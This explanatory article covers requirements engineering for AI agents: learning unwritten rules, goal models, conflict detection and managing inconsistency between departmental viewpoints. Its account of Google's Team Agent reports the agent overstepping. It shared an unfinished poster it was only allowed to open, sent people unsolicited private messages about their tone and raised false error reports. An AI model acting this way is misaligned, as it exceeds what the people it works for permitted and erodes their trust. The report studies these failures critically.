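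Records of what people did can be more useful than rules. If the carrier's records show parcels arriving all week, while the warehouse system shows a burst of entries every Friday, the agent can infer a delay without asking anybody. It could do this in minutes for every parcel in the past five years. But neither record would show why staff wait or how they choose the parcels. To learn that, the agent would need some access to the staff.

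### Google's Team Agent

Companies are starting to give agents that access by adding them to teams. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's trial of an experimental agent called Team Agent. Over five months, more than 20 teams of researchers, product developers and technical support staff let it into their group chats, shared documents and lists of software bugs to fix. It had its own account and a separate memory for each team. It could also act without being asked, for example by reporting bugs, scheduling meetings, creating documents or sending people private messages. It produced more than 11,000 responses.

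In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They chose some who liked it and some who didn't, and opinions ranged from "lifesaver" to a nuisance that people had learned to ignore. One person had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, when a technical lead asked the agent for a design document, it found that one and the lead approved it. Another person said that the agent had found a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried.

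But the agent often misread the teams' unwritten rules. It treated every file in a shared folder as current and confidently quoted old or speculative notes. When two versions of a document differed, it reported a contradiction. One team arrived in the morning to find many comments about errors that didn't exist, and developers lost time dealing with them. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into new documents that nobody opened.

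The agent was also bad at working out who did what. One participant said that it had tagged the team's vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs, although fixing them was not an executive's job. Another had told colleagues that a poster was coming along well and that they would see it soon. The agent promptly posted the link, although the poster was unfinished and its author didn't want anyone to see it yet. The agent had permission to open the file but couldn't tell that this didn't include permission to share it.

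The agent also mistook healthy debate for conflict. When people added new points of view in a chat, it offered to set up a meeting between them, though their discussion was going fine in the chat. One participant pointed out that this is awkward, because somebody then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted. The agent did better when it could rely on something countable. For example, it noticed that two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members and suggested that they move to a side thread.

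The agent could probably have avoided some of these failures by asking. Any team member could have told it which documents were current and who handled bugs. But colleagues use tone and shared history to tell a lively argument from a quarrel, and they might struggle to explain how they do it.

The study shows that access to a team's conversations doesn't by itself teach an agent the team's rules, though it doesn't rule out that an agent could learn them. Team Agent's developers built it to be helpful and highly proactive from the start, whereas Mackay spent six weeks only watching. Several participants wanted the agent to earn its freedom in stages, like a new employee, and one team limited it to low-stakes jobs in its own chat, where people could correct it. Nobody tested whether a quieter agent would have learned more. When one participant corrected the agent by asking it to respond less,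 it agreed, but the participant couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the instruction.

The evidence is qualitative and comes from one company, whose employees are unusually willing to experiment with AI. The researchers relied on what people told them, so they couldn't measure how often the agent made each kind of mistake. Four of the 17 participants had used the agent for only a week. Some of the paper's authors had developed the agent, but they saw only anonymized quotations from the interviews and the final findings.

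### Writing the unwritten rules down

If presence isn't enough, an organization can try to write its unwritten rules down for its agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports that Yahoo has turned engineering know-how into 87 "skills". Each is a short package of instructions for a coding agent, covering what to do, which tools to use and what limits to respect, and it can include a script that checks the result. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey measured how the engineers felt about the skills, but not whether their agents broke fewer unwritten rules.

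Giving an agent more text can make it perform worse. Many software projects now include a file that explains the project to coding agents. Bakal cites one experiment in which such files cut the agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they made agents less likely to complete their tasks and raised costs by over 20%. Bakal's explanation is that unstructured files do harm and well-organized knowledge helps. This is plausible, but the Yahoo survey didn't compare the two.

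Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest a particular structure. They think the main trouble with written rules is that they say when to do something and omit the cases where doing it went wrong. Their method is called O-I-B-A-R, after its five parts: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. One of their examples concerns customers who dispute a price or a refund:

- **OPEN** states a judgment that could turn out to be wrong: support staff should acknowledge the customer's feelings before discussing a solution.
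- **IS** records when the judgment holds: the customer is visibly upset and hasn't yet said what they want.
- **BUT** records a real failure: a customer kept asking for the refund amount, and grew angrier with every sympathetic reply.

Comparing IS with BUT should reveal the one thing that changed, which here is whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a number. The agent tries to settle that question before it acts. If it can't, it passes the case to a person, who knows exactly what to judge. Li and Zhao consider this better than the usual instruction to "escalate complex cases", which leaves "complex" undefined. ACTION is what the agent or person then does, and RESULT is what happens. A bad result may mean that the rule's boundary needs to move, or that the rule depends on something nobody had thought of, such as whether similar customers got more money.

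In the warehouse example, OPEN might be "pay the refund within a day of the system's acceptance date, and the customer will have it promptly". The BUT would be a parcel that arrived on Monday but did not get its acceptance date until Friday. The agent would then know to ask when each parcel arrived.

The method has a sensible basis, because people describe incidents far more readily than skills. Goguen and Linde mention a study of photocopier repairers who trained newcomers by telling "war stories" about faults that the manuals didn't cover. Asking for such stories follows Goguen and Linde's advice not to ask people to describe what they don't normally describe. Li and Zhao acknowledge that interviewers have collected critical incidents from experts for decades. They support their own version with worked examples but haven't yet tested it in an organization.

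Li and Zhao also consider when to stop looking for exceptions. If each new case has a probability *p* of revealing a factor that the rules don't cover, the chance of seeing *T* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*T*. After 100 refunds without a surprise, the retailer could be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3%, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that the mix of cases stays the same and that people report what goes wrong. If staff stop reporting failures, the rules will look complete when they aren't, which Li and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability".

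*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes collecting what people reveal while working with AI assistants, instead of asking them to write anything. In the paper's example, Alice is struggling with a login system. Her assistant queries Bob's, which has kept his reasoning from a similar job three months earlier. She gets the answer, credited to Bob, without interrupting him. Sundaresan calls such traces "residues" of tacit knowledge. They may include the reasons behind a decision, but they leave out physical skill and whatever a group knows only collectively. A warehouse worker who never talks to an AI assistant would leave no residue. Sundaresan has built a prototype but hasn't yet measured whether it helps an organization.

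### What constant observation costs

All these methods depend on people talking openly, and being observed can discourage that. Several people in the Google study felt that Team Agent was watching them, and one compared it to Big Brother. It sent some people private messages about their tone, including one about a sarcastic joke that it had taken seriously. One participant now felt a need to be "super positive all the time", and another suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some moved sensitive matters, such as hiring, to private chats without the agent. Qadri and colleagues didn't measure these changes, but if they are real, the agent was driving away the conversations it might have learned most from.

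To protect privacy, the agent's developers let teams tag any message or document they didn't want it to read, and they prevented it from using what people told it in private when it was working in the group chat. The second rule made the agent less useful. One participant compared it with a human program manager, who uses what they hear in confidence to decide what to do in the group, without repeating it. To do the same, an agent would have to judge what it may reveal, and another participant said that even engineers sometimes get this wrong.

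Studies of how monitoring by human supervisors affects knowledge sharing have had mixed results. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers who shared less knowledge when their superiors monitored them closely. In another study, monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct made no significant difference. The purpose of the monitoring, or at least what employees believe it to be, may therefore matter. Hivemind is meant to reduce the worry about being monitored by leaving each person's knowledge in a store they control. Sundaresan hypothesizes that this will make people share more.

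Li and Zhao see a similar risk in their own proposal. A repairer's story about a botched job is harmless over lunch, but in O-I-B-A-R it could become a permanent, dated record that a manager might look up before the next pay review. Likewise, if the warehouse staff explain the Friday routine and the agent reports it to finance as a cause of late refunds, naming the people on that shift, the staff will probably be more careful the next time it asks.

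## How does a goal model bring a conflict to light?

Even if the retailer's agent carefully lists what people want, the list won't show which wishes conflict. It could include "pay within a day" and "check large refunds for fraud" for months before anybody noticed a problem. A goal model is a diagram, sometimes backed by logical formulas, that links each wish to the reasons behind it, the steps that would achieve it and the people or machines that must carry out those steps. If the goals are precise enough, an engineer can then work out, before anything is built, when they will conflict.

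### From reasons to responsibilities

KAOS, which stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is the most formal of the well-known methods. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) describes how an analyst using KAOS searches documents and interview notes for statements of intention. For each one, the analyst asks why somebody wants it, which leads to a higher goal, and how to achieve it, which leads to subgoals.

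Support, for example, wants the retailer to pay refunds within a day. Asking why gives the goal behind this wish, which is that customers trust the retailer's refunds. Asking how gives the steps for paying that quickly: warehouse staff record each parcel on the day it arrives, the agent orders the payment as soon as they do, and the bank moves the money the same day.

The analyst keeps splitting goals until a single actor can take responsibility for each one. An actor is a person, device or program, and it can be responsible only for what it can observe and control. Assigning the goals also separates requirements on the agent, such as ordering the payment, from expectations, such as the work of the staff and the bank.

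Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a safety system for a nuclear power plant. The system should inject cooling water when the pressure is low, except while the plant is starting up or cooling down normally. The software can read the pressure, but it can't detect whether the plant is starting up. They therefore give part of the job to the operator, who presses one button to block injection when a startup begins and another to restore it when the startup ends. Every goal now has an actor that can achieve it, but the plant's safety depends on the operator remembering to press both buttons.

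KAOS deals with this by having the analyst negate each goal and assumption and ask whether the result could happen. For example, the operator might press the first button at the wrong time or forget the second. Such a circumstance is an obstacle if it is possible in the domain and would defeat a goal.

The same step would help the retailer's agent. Negating "staff record each parcel on the day it arrives" gives "staff record some parcels later", which is what happens with the parcels they set aside until Friday. The agent could identify this possibility mechanically, without suspecting a problem, but it would have to ask the warehouse or check its records to find out whether it happens.

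### Actors who depend on one another

Eric Yu's i* (pronounced "i star"), from the 1990s, emphasizes relationships between actors more. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) summarizes its basic pattern, in which one actor depends on another for a goal, a task or a resource. The customer depends on the agent for the money. The agent depends on finance for the result of the fraud check and on the warehouse staff to record the parcel. The warehouse staff don't depend on the others for anything in the refund process. An i* diagram would therefore show that the process relies on people who get nothing out of it, which is a good reason to talk to them early.

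The method also covers softgoals, which are goals with no clear point of completion, such as "customers trust our refunds". A design meets a softgoal to a degree, and analysts mark whether each task helps or hurts it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) models AI agents in this way. In its model, checking the details of an action before the agent takes it strongly helps security and safety. Taking the action adds to costs, and it hurts security because the action may be unauthorized. The retailer's fraud check would similarly help "low fraud losses" and hurt "customer trust".

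The Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL), a successor to i* that became part of an international telecommunications standard, lets analysts assign numbers to these links and calculate how well each option serves each actor. People have to choose these numbers, and support and finance would probably choose different ones. A GRL model could show that the fraud check works against support's goals, but a score wouldn't identify the refunds for which it is impossible to follow both departments' rules.

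### Goals that agree most of the time

Support's and finance's goals are compatible for most refunds but conflict for some. Requirements engineers call this weaker kind of conflict divergence. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) presents methods for finding and resolving it.

The usual example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running it when there is methane in the air could cause an explosion, so its controller has two goals:

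- The pump is on when the water is high: □(hw → ○po)
- The pump is off when there is methane: □(m → ○¬po)

Here *hw* stands for high water, *m* for methane and *po* for "the pump is on". The square means "always", and the circle means "at the next moment". A controller can satisfy both goals as long as high water and methane never occur together. The boundary condition is the circumstance in which they do, written ◇(hw ∧ m), where the diamond means "at some time".

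*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, by Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, gives the definition in three parts. *Dom* stands for what is known about the domain, *G*₁ to *G*ₙ for the goals and *BC* for the proposed boundary condition.

1. Logical inconsistency: {Dom, BC, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false. If the boundary condition occurs, the goals can't all hold.
2. Minimality: {Dom, BC, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for each *i*. Dropping any one goal removes the contradiction, so every goal listed is part of the conflict.
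3. Non-triviality: BC ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ). The boundary condition must be more than a statement that the goals aren't all met.

High water with methane passes these tests. The pump would have to be both on and off at the next moment, and if either goal were dropped, the pump could satisfy the other. The condition also differs from "at least one goal fails", since a broken pump could violate the first goal even with no methane in the mine.

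### Testing the refund case

The same test works on the retailer's two goals. Suppose that the one-day deadline and the fraud check both start when the parcel arrives.

- **G1:** The company pays every refund within a day.
- **G2:** The company pays no refund above $200 before its fraud check ends.
- **BC:** Somebody is due a refund above $200 whose check takes longer than a day.

G1 and G2 are inconsistent for a $250 refund whose check lasts three days, because G1 requires the company to pay by the end of the first day and G2 forbids it to pay until the third. The condition is minimal because dropping either goal removes the contradiction. The company could wait for the check if G1 were dropped, or pay at once if G2 were. The condition is also non-trivial because it is narrower than "G1 and G2 aren't both met," which would include a $40 refund that somebody forgot for a week. Forgetting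 that refund would be a mistake, but it wouldn't put the departments in conflict.

The result depends on the domain as well as the goals. If finance always finished its checks within a day, that fact would belong in *Dom* and the boundary condition could never occur. The condition would then fail the minimality test, because dropping a goal can't make an impossible circumstance possible.

Once the agent knows the boundary condition, it can report which refunds support and finance disagree about, and count them. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle in which engineers identify a conflict, assess how likely and how severe it is, and then resolve it. The number of refunds affects how to resolve this conflict, because a manager could deal with three a month personally, but the retailer would need a rule for three thousand.

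### Ways out of the conflict

One way to resolve a divergence is to weaken a goal. In the nuclear example, the original goal was to inject water whenever the pressure was low, which clashed with a goal to avoid injection during normal startups and cool-downs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier wrote the boundary condition into the first goal as an exception.

Doing the same to G1 gives "the company pays every refund within a day, except refunds above $200 whose check takes longer than a day". This removes the contradiction but leaves those refunds without a deadline. A customer could wait a month without anyone breaking a rule, and finance would have less reason to hurry. Support should ask for a new deadline in return, such as payment within a day after the check ends. Finance could instead weaken G2 by letting the company pay whenever a check overruns, though people who learned of this might save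 their false claims for the busiest week of the year. Raising the $200 threshold would only reduce the number of refunds in conflict.

Another way is to prevent the circumstance. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (Luo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as adding a rule that the boundary condition must never occur. The retailer could hire more people to do checks, or it could start each check when the customer asks to return the goods, so that most of the work is done before the parcel arrives. Neither department would have to give up its goal, but somebody would have to pay for the extra staff or reorganize the work.

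The retailer could also go back to the question "why?" and look for another way to serve the higher goals. Support wants customers to trust the company, and finance wants to limit losses from fraud. A provisional credit on the first day, which becomes final when the check ends, might do both. The agent should then test the new goals in the same way. If customers can spend the credit immediately, the new boundary condition is that somebody spends it and then fails the check. The retailer could prevent that loss by waiting until the check ends to ship anything bought with the credit. But a customer who needs the $250 for rent would still have to wait, because store credit can't be used to pay a landlord.

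There is no formula for choosing the best of these. Luo and colleagues cite van Lamsweerde's view that finding reasonable new goals is an open problem, because it takes a lot of experience. The departments also have to bargain over who bears the burden, or agree to live with the inconsistency for a while.

### Programs that search for boundary conditions

The refund conflict is easy to find by hand because there are only two goals. With twenty goals, somebody will probably miss a conflict. The 1998 method offered a few templates, each with a ready-made boundary condition for goals of a certain form, but many goals don't fit any template.

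Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues removed most of that restriction. Their program builds a graph of every way the goals could all hold, then looks for circumstances that fall outside it. They tried it on six small case studies from the research literature, including an elevator, a railroad crossing and the London Ambulance Service, and on three of the older templates. The program took less than 12 seconds on each. For the railroad crossing, it reported the danger of an open gate as a train approaches. The method can miss some boundary conditions, and its answers are hard to read, such as the formula for the ambulance service, which contained 58 logical operators.

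The 2018 program starts with fragments of the goals and domain properties, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the formulas that come closest to passing the three-part test. It found at least one boundary condition in each of 16 case studies, although one search took more than nine hours. The older program had failed to finish six of those cases within three hours. When Luo and colleagues ran the 2018 program ten times on each of the same 16 cases, it found no boundary conditions in six of them.

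A successful search usually finds too many boundary conditions. Luo and colleagues got an average of about 41 for the mine pump. Removing any that were special cases of others left between four and five. They then removed a condition whenever ruling out another would also rule it out, which left between one and two. In the run they show in detail, the only condition left was the obvious one, high water with methane.

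The refund case suggests one reason for the excess. The condition "somebody pays a $40 refund late, or pays a $250 refund before its check ends" is inconsistent with G1 and G2 together. If the retailer drops G1, the late $40 refund is allowed, and if it drops G2, the early $250 refund is allowed. The condition also isn't the full negation of the goals, since it leaves out refunds of other sizes. It therefore meets all three parts of the definition, even though it only describes people breaking rules they could have followed. Luo and colleagues found something similar in the mine, where one reported condition covered five circumstances, and four of them were simply violations of the goal about high water.

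A better question is whether any system could avoid the condition. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues tested this with a program that tries to construct a controller that avoids it. No controller can prevent high water and methane from occurring together, but one can avoid another of the boundary conditions their search found.

This affects one of their most striking results. They weakened the flooding goal to require the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. Their program still reported 43 boundary conditions, which they thought needed further attention. But a pump that runs exactly when the water was high and the air was clear a moment earlier would satisfy both goals whatever the water and gas did, so none of the 43 can force it to break either goal. The more serious danger is that the mine could flood with the pump off while methane lingers. The weakened goals allow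 this, so no search based on them would report it.

Most of the case studies were controllers and communication protocols, for which researchers had already written precise formulas. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applies automatic checking to goals that include privacy and autonomy. The software translates a goal model into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...", which lawyers and doctors can read. In a test on a network of medical sensors worn by a patient, it found a conflict when the patient limits their consent during outdoor monitoring, since stopping would defeat the monitoring goal and continuing would ignore the patient's choice. People have to settle the conflicts that the system can't resolve. With only one case study, it is hard to know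 how well the method would handle a whole company.

### Can a language model build the goal model?

Conversations have to be turned into goals before this analysis can begin. *Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) used GPT-4o to do this with 34 interviews in which students asked other students about apps they used. The model processed four turns of conversation at a time and listed the goals it found. The researchers repeated this ten times, merged the near-duplicates, and then had the model link higher goals to lower ones by writing a short program.

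GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the interviewers had listed, or about 69%, and 30 more that they had missed. (The paper's headline figure of 62.0% matches 173 as a share of all 279 goals on either list.) The model was 98.7% accurate at pointing to the words in the transcript that supported each goal. In one of its rare errors, it listed the goal "Express appreciation for personalized playlists" for a student who had only said that they liked the feature. The interviewers also made up goals. One listed searching for songs by title, although the student had talked about searching by mood or keyword.

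The links between goals were less reliable. The model was right about 72.2% of the pairs the researchers checked, about half of which it had linked. People find this hard too. The two researchers agreed only modestly on their first 50 pairs, and had to write four rules about what counts as a refinement before they agreed well. A later study, *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026), applied the same method to 43 interviews using a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini. One of its authors checked 15 of the goal models and judged 82% of the links correct. The comparable figure for GPT-4o, counting only the links it made, was about 76%. The gap is small, and the interviews and checks were different, so it is weak evidence of progress.

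Written documents gave similar results. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering*, Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 extract actors and goals from descriptions of four software projects, while a second model, Llama 3.3, criticized its drafts. They scored the results out of 1 using F1, which combines precision (how much of the output was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it included). The best scores were 0.76 for actors, 0.62 for high-level goals and 0.61 for low-level goals. For low-level goals, precision was 0.78 but recall was only 0.51. The critic raised the best low-level score from 0.53 to 0.61. The researchers recommend using the system to speed up manual work, not to replace it.

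These scores come from a program that compared the wording of the goals with a reference list, so they also depend on how the researchers wrote that list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones would probably do better. Each interview had only one stakeholder, and Arnaudo and colleagues excluded quality goals such as security, which i* treats as softgoals. None of the three studies tested whether a model could find a divergence between two departments. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), the models acknowledged a conflict between instructions in 72% of cases when asked directly but in only 22% of ordinary answers, so the retailer's agent should probably check for conflicts as a separate step.

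### What the logic misses

Even a perfect search covers only the goals that somebody has written down. Suppose a fraud check ends after an hour and shows that a claim is false. G1 still requires the company to pay within a day, because it covers "every refund". G2 doesn't forbid the payment, because the check has ended. The two goals are consistent, and an agent that followed them would pay the false claim. Finance left out "don't pay claims that fail the check" because it seemed too obvious to mention.

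The logic also doesn't determine which side should give way, because minimality guarantees that dropping either goal would end the conflict. In the mine, most people would rather risk a flood than an explosion. Support and finance may not agree on which goal matters more, and the answer depends on who has authority over refunds, which none of the formulas represent.

A more practical criticism is that few companies seem to use goal models. Alistair Mavin and others argued in 2017 that the approach had attracted a great deal of research but showed limited evidence of use in industry. The best-documented evidence to the contrary is in van Lamsweerde's 2004 keynote paper, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, which reports that a university spin-off had used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, including a newspaper's back office, supermarket discounts and drug dispatching. The paper gives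 model sizes for seven projects, ranging from 56 to 640 goals. A medium-sized project took one or two consultants two to five months and produced a requirements document of 100 to 300 pages.

Van Lamsweerde reports that most customers considered these documents far better than any they had seen, and that managers studied the goal diagrams closely, especially the parts that showed alternatives. Looking for obstacles also turned up missing requirements in many projects. This shows that companies can use the method, but the evidence comes from the people who developed it, and they didn't compare it with a cheaper method on similar projects. One specialist firm did all twenty projects, so they also don't show that the method had spread.

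The projects also provide little evidence for the formal side of the method. Van Lamsweerde says most involved no formal analysis, though using the refinement patterns informally helped reveal missing goals. Less skilled analysts needed more guidance to build good models. Building the goal model took about a third of the effort, which language models might reduce, but writing up the interviews and extracting information from other sources took almost as much. Checking the model with stakeholders, negotiating alternatives and revising the documents took only 9%, and much of that work still needs people.

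Several projects also had goals that a system can meet only in a certain percentage of cases, and van Lamsweerde knew of no method for handling these that was both simple and precise. This is a problem for the refund case, because a real support department would more likely promise that 95% of refunds arrive within a day. If large refunds with slow checks make up 3% of the total, the retailer can meet both that target and G2, so there is no divergence unless the share grows after the system is running. Support would meet its target even though the people owed those refunds would wait just as long as before.

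## Should conflicting accounts be reconciled or kept side by side?

The goal model of the refund case combined both departments' wishes in one list, as though support and finance meant the same thing by "pay" and "a day". The agent could instead keep a separate account for each department, in that department's own terms, and look for disagreements between them. Requirements engineers call such an account a viewpoint, meaning one party's partial description of a problem, recorded along with its owner, notation and history.

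### From CORE to ViewPoints

*Viewpoints* (Sommerville and Sawyer, 1997) traces the idea to CORE, a method that Mullery published in 1979. A viewpoint in CORE was anything that processed information, such as a department or a machine. For each viewpoint, the analyst made a table of its inputs and their sources, what it did with them, and where the results went. Comparing the tables exposed gaps. For example, if the warehouse's table shows "goods accepted" going to the agent, the agent's table should list it as an input. British defense contractors and European aerospace firms used CORE widely, but few others did.

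*Requirements validation through viewpoint resolution* (Leite and Freeman, 1991) uses differences between viewpoints to check requirements early in a project. It defines a viewpoint as a mental position that somebody takes when looking at a problem, identified by the person and the role, so one person can have several. The retailer's head of support might describe refunds rather differently as a manager than as a member of a fraud committee. *Requirements elicitation through viewpoint control in a natural language environment* (Messaoudi, 1994) describes viewpoint resolution as comparing different views of a situation and reconciling them.

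The ViewPoints framework, which Anthony Finkelstein, Jeff Kramer, Bashar Nuseibeh and others published in 1992, removed the pressure to reconcile. Each owner can change a ViewPoint without making it agree with the others. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh (1996), in *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management*, list five slots that every ViewPoint has. Support and finance might fill them like this:

| Slot | What it holds | Support | Finance |
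|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The notation | Plain sentences | A spreadsheet of amounts and risks |
| Domain | The area of concern | What customers go through after a return | Losses from false claims |
| Specification | The statements themselves | Every refund goes out within a day | No refund above $200 goes out before its check ends |
| Work plan | How to build and check the specification | Read complaints monthly; compare deadlines with finance | Review losses quarterly; compare deadlines with support |
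| Work record | What the owner did, and why | Set the deadline in March; found a conflict with finance, still open | Set the threshold two years ago; reason unknown |

Each ViewPoint contains rules for comparing it with others, and its owner decides when to apply them. The framework has no central database or referee. *Co-ordinating Distributed ViewPoints* (Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes rules about existence from rules about agreement. An existence rule might require legal's account to include a reason for every refusal in support's account. An agreement rule might require support and finance to start counting "a day" from the same moment. An inconsistency occurs whenever a relationship that should hold does not, so a rule can compare a spreadsheet with a page of prose. The search for boundary conditions, by contrast, requires every goal to be written as a formula.

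Easterbrook and Nuseibeh illustrate the rules with an invented example. Anne draws a diagram of a telephone making a call, and Bob draws one of a telephone receiving a call. One rule requires that if both diagrams contain the same two states, any move between those states in one diagram also appears in the other. Anne's telephone goes from "connected" to "idle" when its user hangs up, but Bob's doesn't. Bob assumes that the call stays open when the person who received it hangs up, as it did on many real telephone systems, so neither has made a mistake, but they mean different things by "connected".

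The work record helps them later, when a check shows that Anne's diagram still lets the receiving side end the call and Bob's has no matching move. Bob's record shows that he once had that move and deleted it, so Anne deletes hers too. With only the finished diagrams, the best guess would have been that Bob forgot the move and should add it.

### Inconsistency as a sign of missing information

When two requirements can't both be met, the usual response is to weaken one. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh think this is often premature, because an inconsistency usually means that somebody needs to find out more. In their example, an operating system was required to finish every command within two seconds. One command needed a lot of disk access, and the designers tried for many days to speed it up and failed. When they went back to the analyst, they learned that they only had to display a message saying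 how long the command would take, because the users had needed prompt feedback that the machine was doing what they had asked.

The retailer's agent could similarly ask support what goes wrong for customers on the second day. If customers call because they have heard nothing, a message on the first day with a payment date might be enough, and finance could keep its check. If they need the money for rent, a message won't help. The question is worth asking, but a single anecdote can't show how many conflicts can be resolved this way. Some are real clashes of interest, which more information will only make clearer.

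Easterbrook and Nuseibeh describe five ways to respond to an inconsistency:

- **Ignore** it if it is isolated and the risk doesn't justify the cost of a repair. As long as slow checks on large refunds are rare enough for a manager to decide each case, the agent could leave both accounts as they are and keep counting.
- **Delay** if the answer depends on information that isn't available yet. Finance may not know how many of the claims it holds turn out to be false. The agent could set a date for the figures and keep the present process until then.
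- **Circumvent** it by changing or disabling the consistency rule that failed. Suppose a rule requires a fraud check in finance's account for every refund above $200 in support's. It would flag refunds for a recalled heater, which finance never wanted to check because the retailer has the serial numbers. The agent should exempt recalls from the rule, and neither department has to give anything up.
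- **Ameliorate** it by taking steps that help without removing it. Starting the fraud checks earlier would leave fewer refunds running late, and the agent would record that some still do.
- **Resolve** it by repairing it at once. This can be as simple as deleting a mistaken sentence or as hard as negotiating a new rule for large refunds.

Only the last of these necessarily ends the disagreement. The first two require the agent to keep monitoring it, so both accounts must still exist.

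### Merging without hiding the disagreement

Somebody will eventually want to see all the accounts together. The original ViewPoints approach required people to make accounts consistent before combining them. In *Analysis of Inconsistency in Graph-Based Viewpoints*, Sabetzadeh and Easterbrook found a way to combine accounts that still conflict, by labeling each part of the merged diagram with what each stakeholder said about it.

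With two stakeholders, each label has two letters: T for true, F for false and M for "maybe", which means that the person hasn't said. For the refund case, with support's letter first, a merge might look like this:

| Statement | Support | Finance | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund goes out within a day | True | True | TT |
| A $250 refund goes out within a day, even if its check is still running | True | False | TF |
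| The customer gets a message when a check begins | True | Silent | TM |
| A claim that fails its check gets no money | Silent | Silent | MM |

The third row is easy to lose in an ordinary summary, where readers could mistake finance's silence for consent. The fourth row is the rule that finance thought too obvious to mention. Neither account contains it, so merging them would produce that row only if the agent or someone else raised the question.

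The method orders the labels by how much information they carry. MM is at the bottom, TM and MF are above it, and TF is above both. To merge two labels, the software takes the lowest one that includes the information in both, so TM and MF give TF. There are nine combinations of letters, plus a tenth label at the top for cases where one person's statements clash with each other after the merge. Sabetzadeh and Easterbrook prove that a merge exists for any finite set of such diagrams if someone has specified how they connect.

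In their example, Bob and Mary design a camera with help from an analyst, Sam. The merge shows that Bob and Mary disagree about whether the shutter is open during focusing, and about whether the user can take a picture before the camera has focused. It also gives the flash the tenth label. Mary has separate states for shooting with and without flash, but Sam matched both to Bob's single "shooting" state, so her two statements about the flash conflict. Sam may have made a mistake, or Bob may think of the flash as a separate device. They can't tell which from the label, but they can use it to identify what to discuss.

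Like Sam, the agent would have to decide which of support's terms correspond to which of finance's before merging anything. Sabetzadeh and Easterbrook assume that the analyst maintains a shared vocabulary. If the two departments mean different things by "paid", the merge could show agreement where there is none.

### When should somebody decide?

The argument for reconciling early is that somebody has to build from the result. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh concede that an inconsistent specification is in effect two versions combined, and that a reader may notice only one of them. A programmer who reads only support's page will write code that pays the $250 refund on the first day, and an auditor who reads only finance's page will report that payment as a fault.

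Contradictions cause more trouble in formal specifications, because in classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a specification contains both "the company pays this refund today" and "the company doesn't pay this refund today". The first statement implies that either the company pays today or the customer owes a million dollars. The second statement rules out the payment, so the customer owes a million dollars.

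The argument for delaying reconciliation is that a system that accepts only consistent statements can't record a disagreement. If support's deadline is already in the database, finance can't enter its fraud check until support agrees to change the deadline, so whoever writes first has an advantage. Easterbrook and colleagues also warn against committing too early. If the agent settles on a three-day wait in the first week, programmers may build the customer messages and accounting around it before anybody asks whether the checks could start earlier.

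These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because builders rarely need every answer at once. They could start with refunds of up to $200, which nobody disputes, while the departments discuss the rest. Waiting becomes a problem when other work depends on the disputed rule, or when staff have to handle refunds before that rule is settled.

Even a finished system may contain known inconsistencies. *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* (Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo) draws on three case studies of NASA projects. In one specification of about 300 pages, a flowchart no longer matched the text it illustrated. Reviews of such documents typically raised several hundred issues, and fixing them all would have cost too much. The developers kept the flowchart because it was still a useful overview, and added a note that the text takes precedence. The researchers had expected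 every inconsistency to be temporary, but concluded that some never get fixed and don't need to be.

That conclusion holds only while the risk stays low. The software for the Ariane 4 rocket didn't handle certain numerical errors, although a safety requirement called for handling all of them. The developers had left out that handling to save memory and improve performance, after an analysis correctly showed that the errors could never occur in flight. Nobody repeated the analysis when the software was reused on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. One of the errors did occur, and the rocket was lost.

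The researchers in one of the NASA studies handled a similar problem more carefully. A spacecraft's main and backup computers could behave differently if a fault occurred in the last three seconds of a critical sequence. Nobody had written the sequences yet, and a pause at the end of each would remove the problem. The researchers recommended waiting, and recorded that someone must revisit the problem once the sequences existed. If the retailer's agent postpones a decision, it should also record which events would reopen it, such as finance delivering its figures or the number of late refunds doubling.

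People may also deny that there is anything to decide. Nuseibeh and colleagues found that developers often answered a reported inconsistency with "your model's wrong" or "we already fixed that", especially when the report was public. Some of these replies led to useful discussions about what the documents meant, while others were just ways to save face. So an agent might do better to ask each department privately what it assumed than to announce an error in a meeting.

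### Does keeping accounts apart help?

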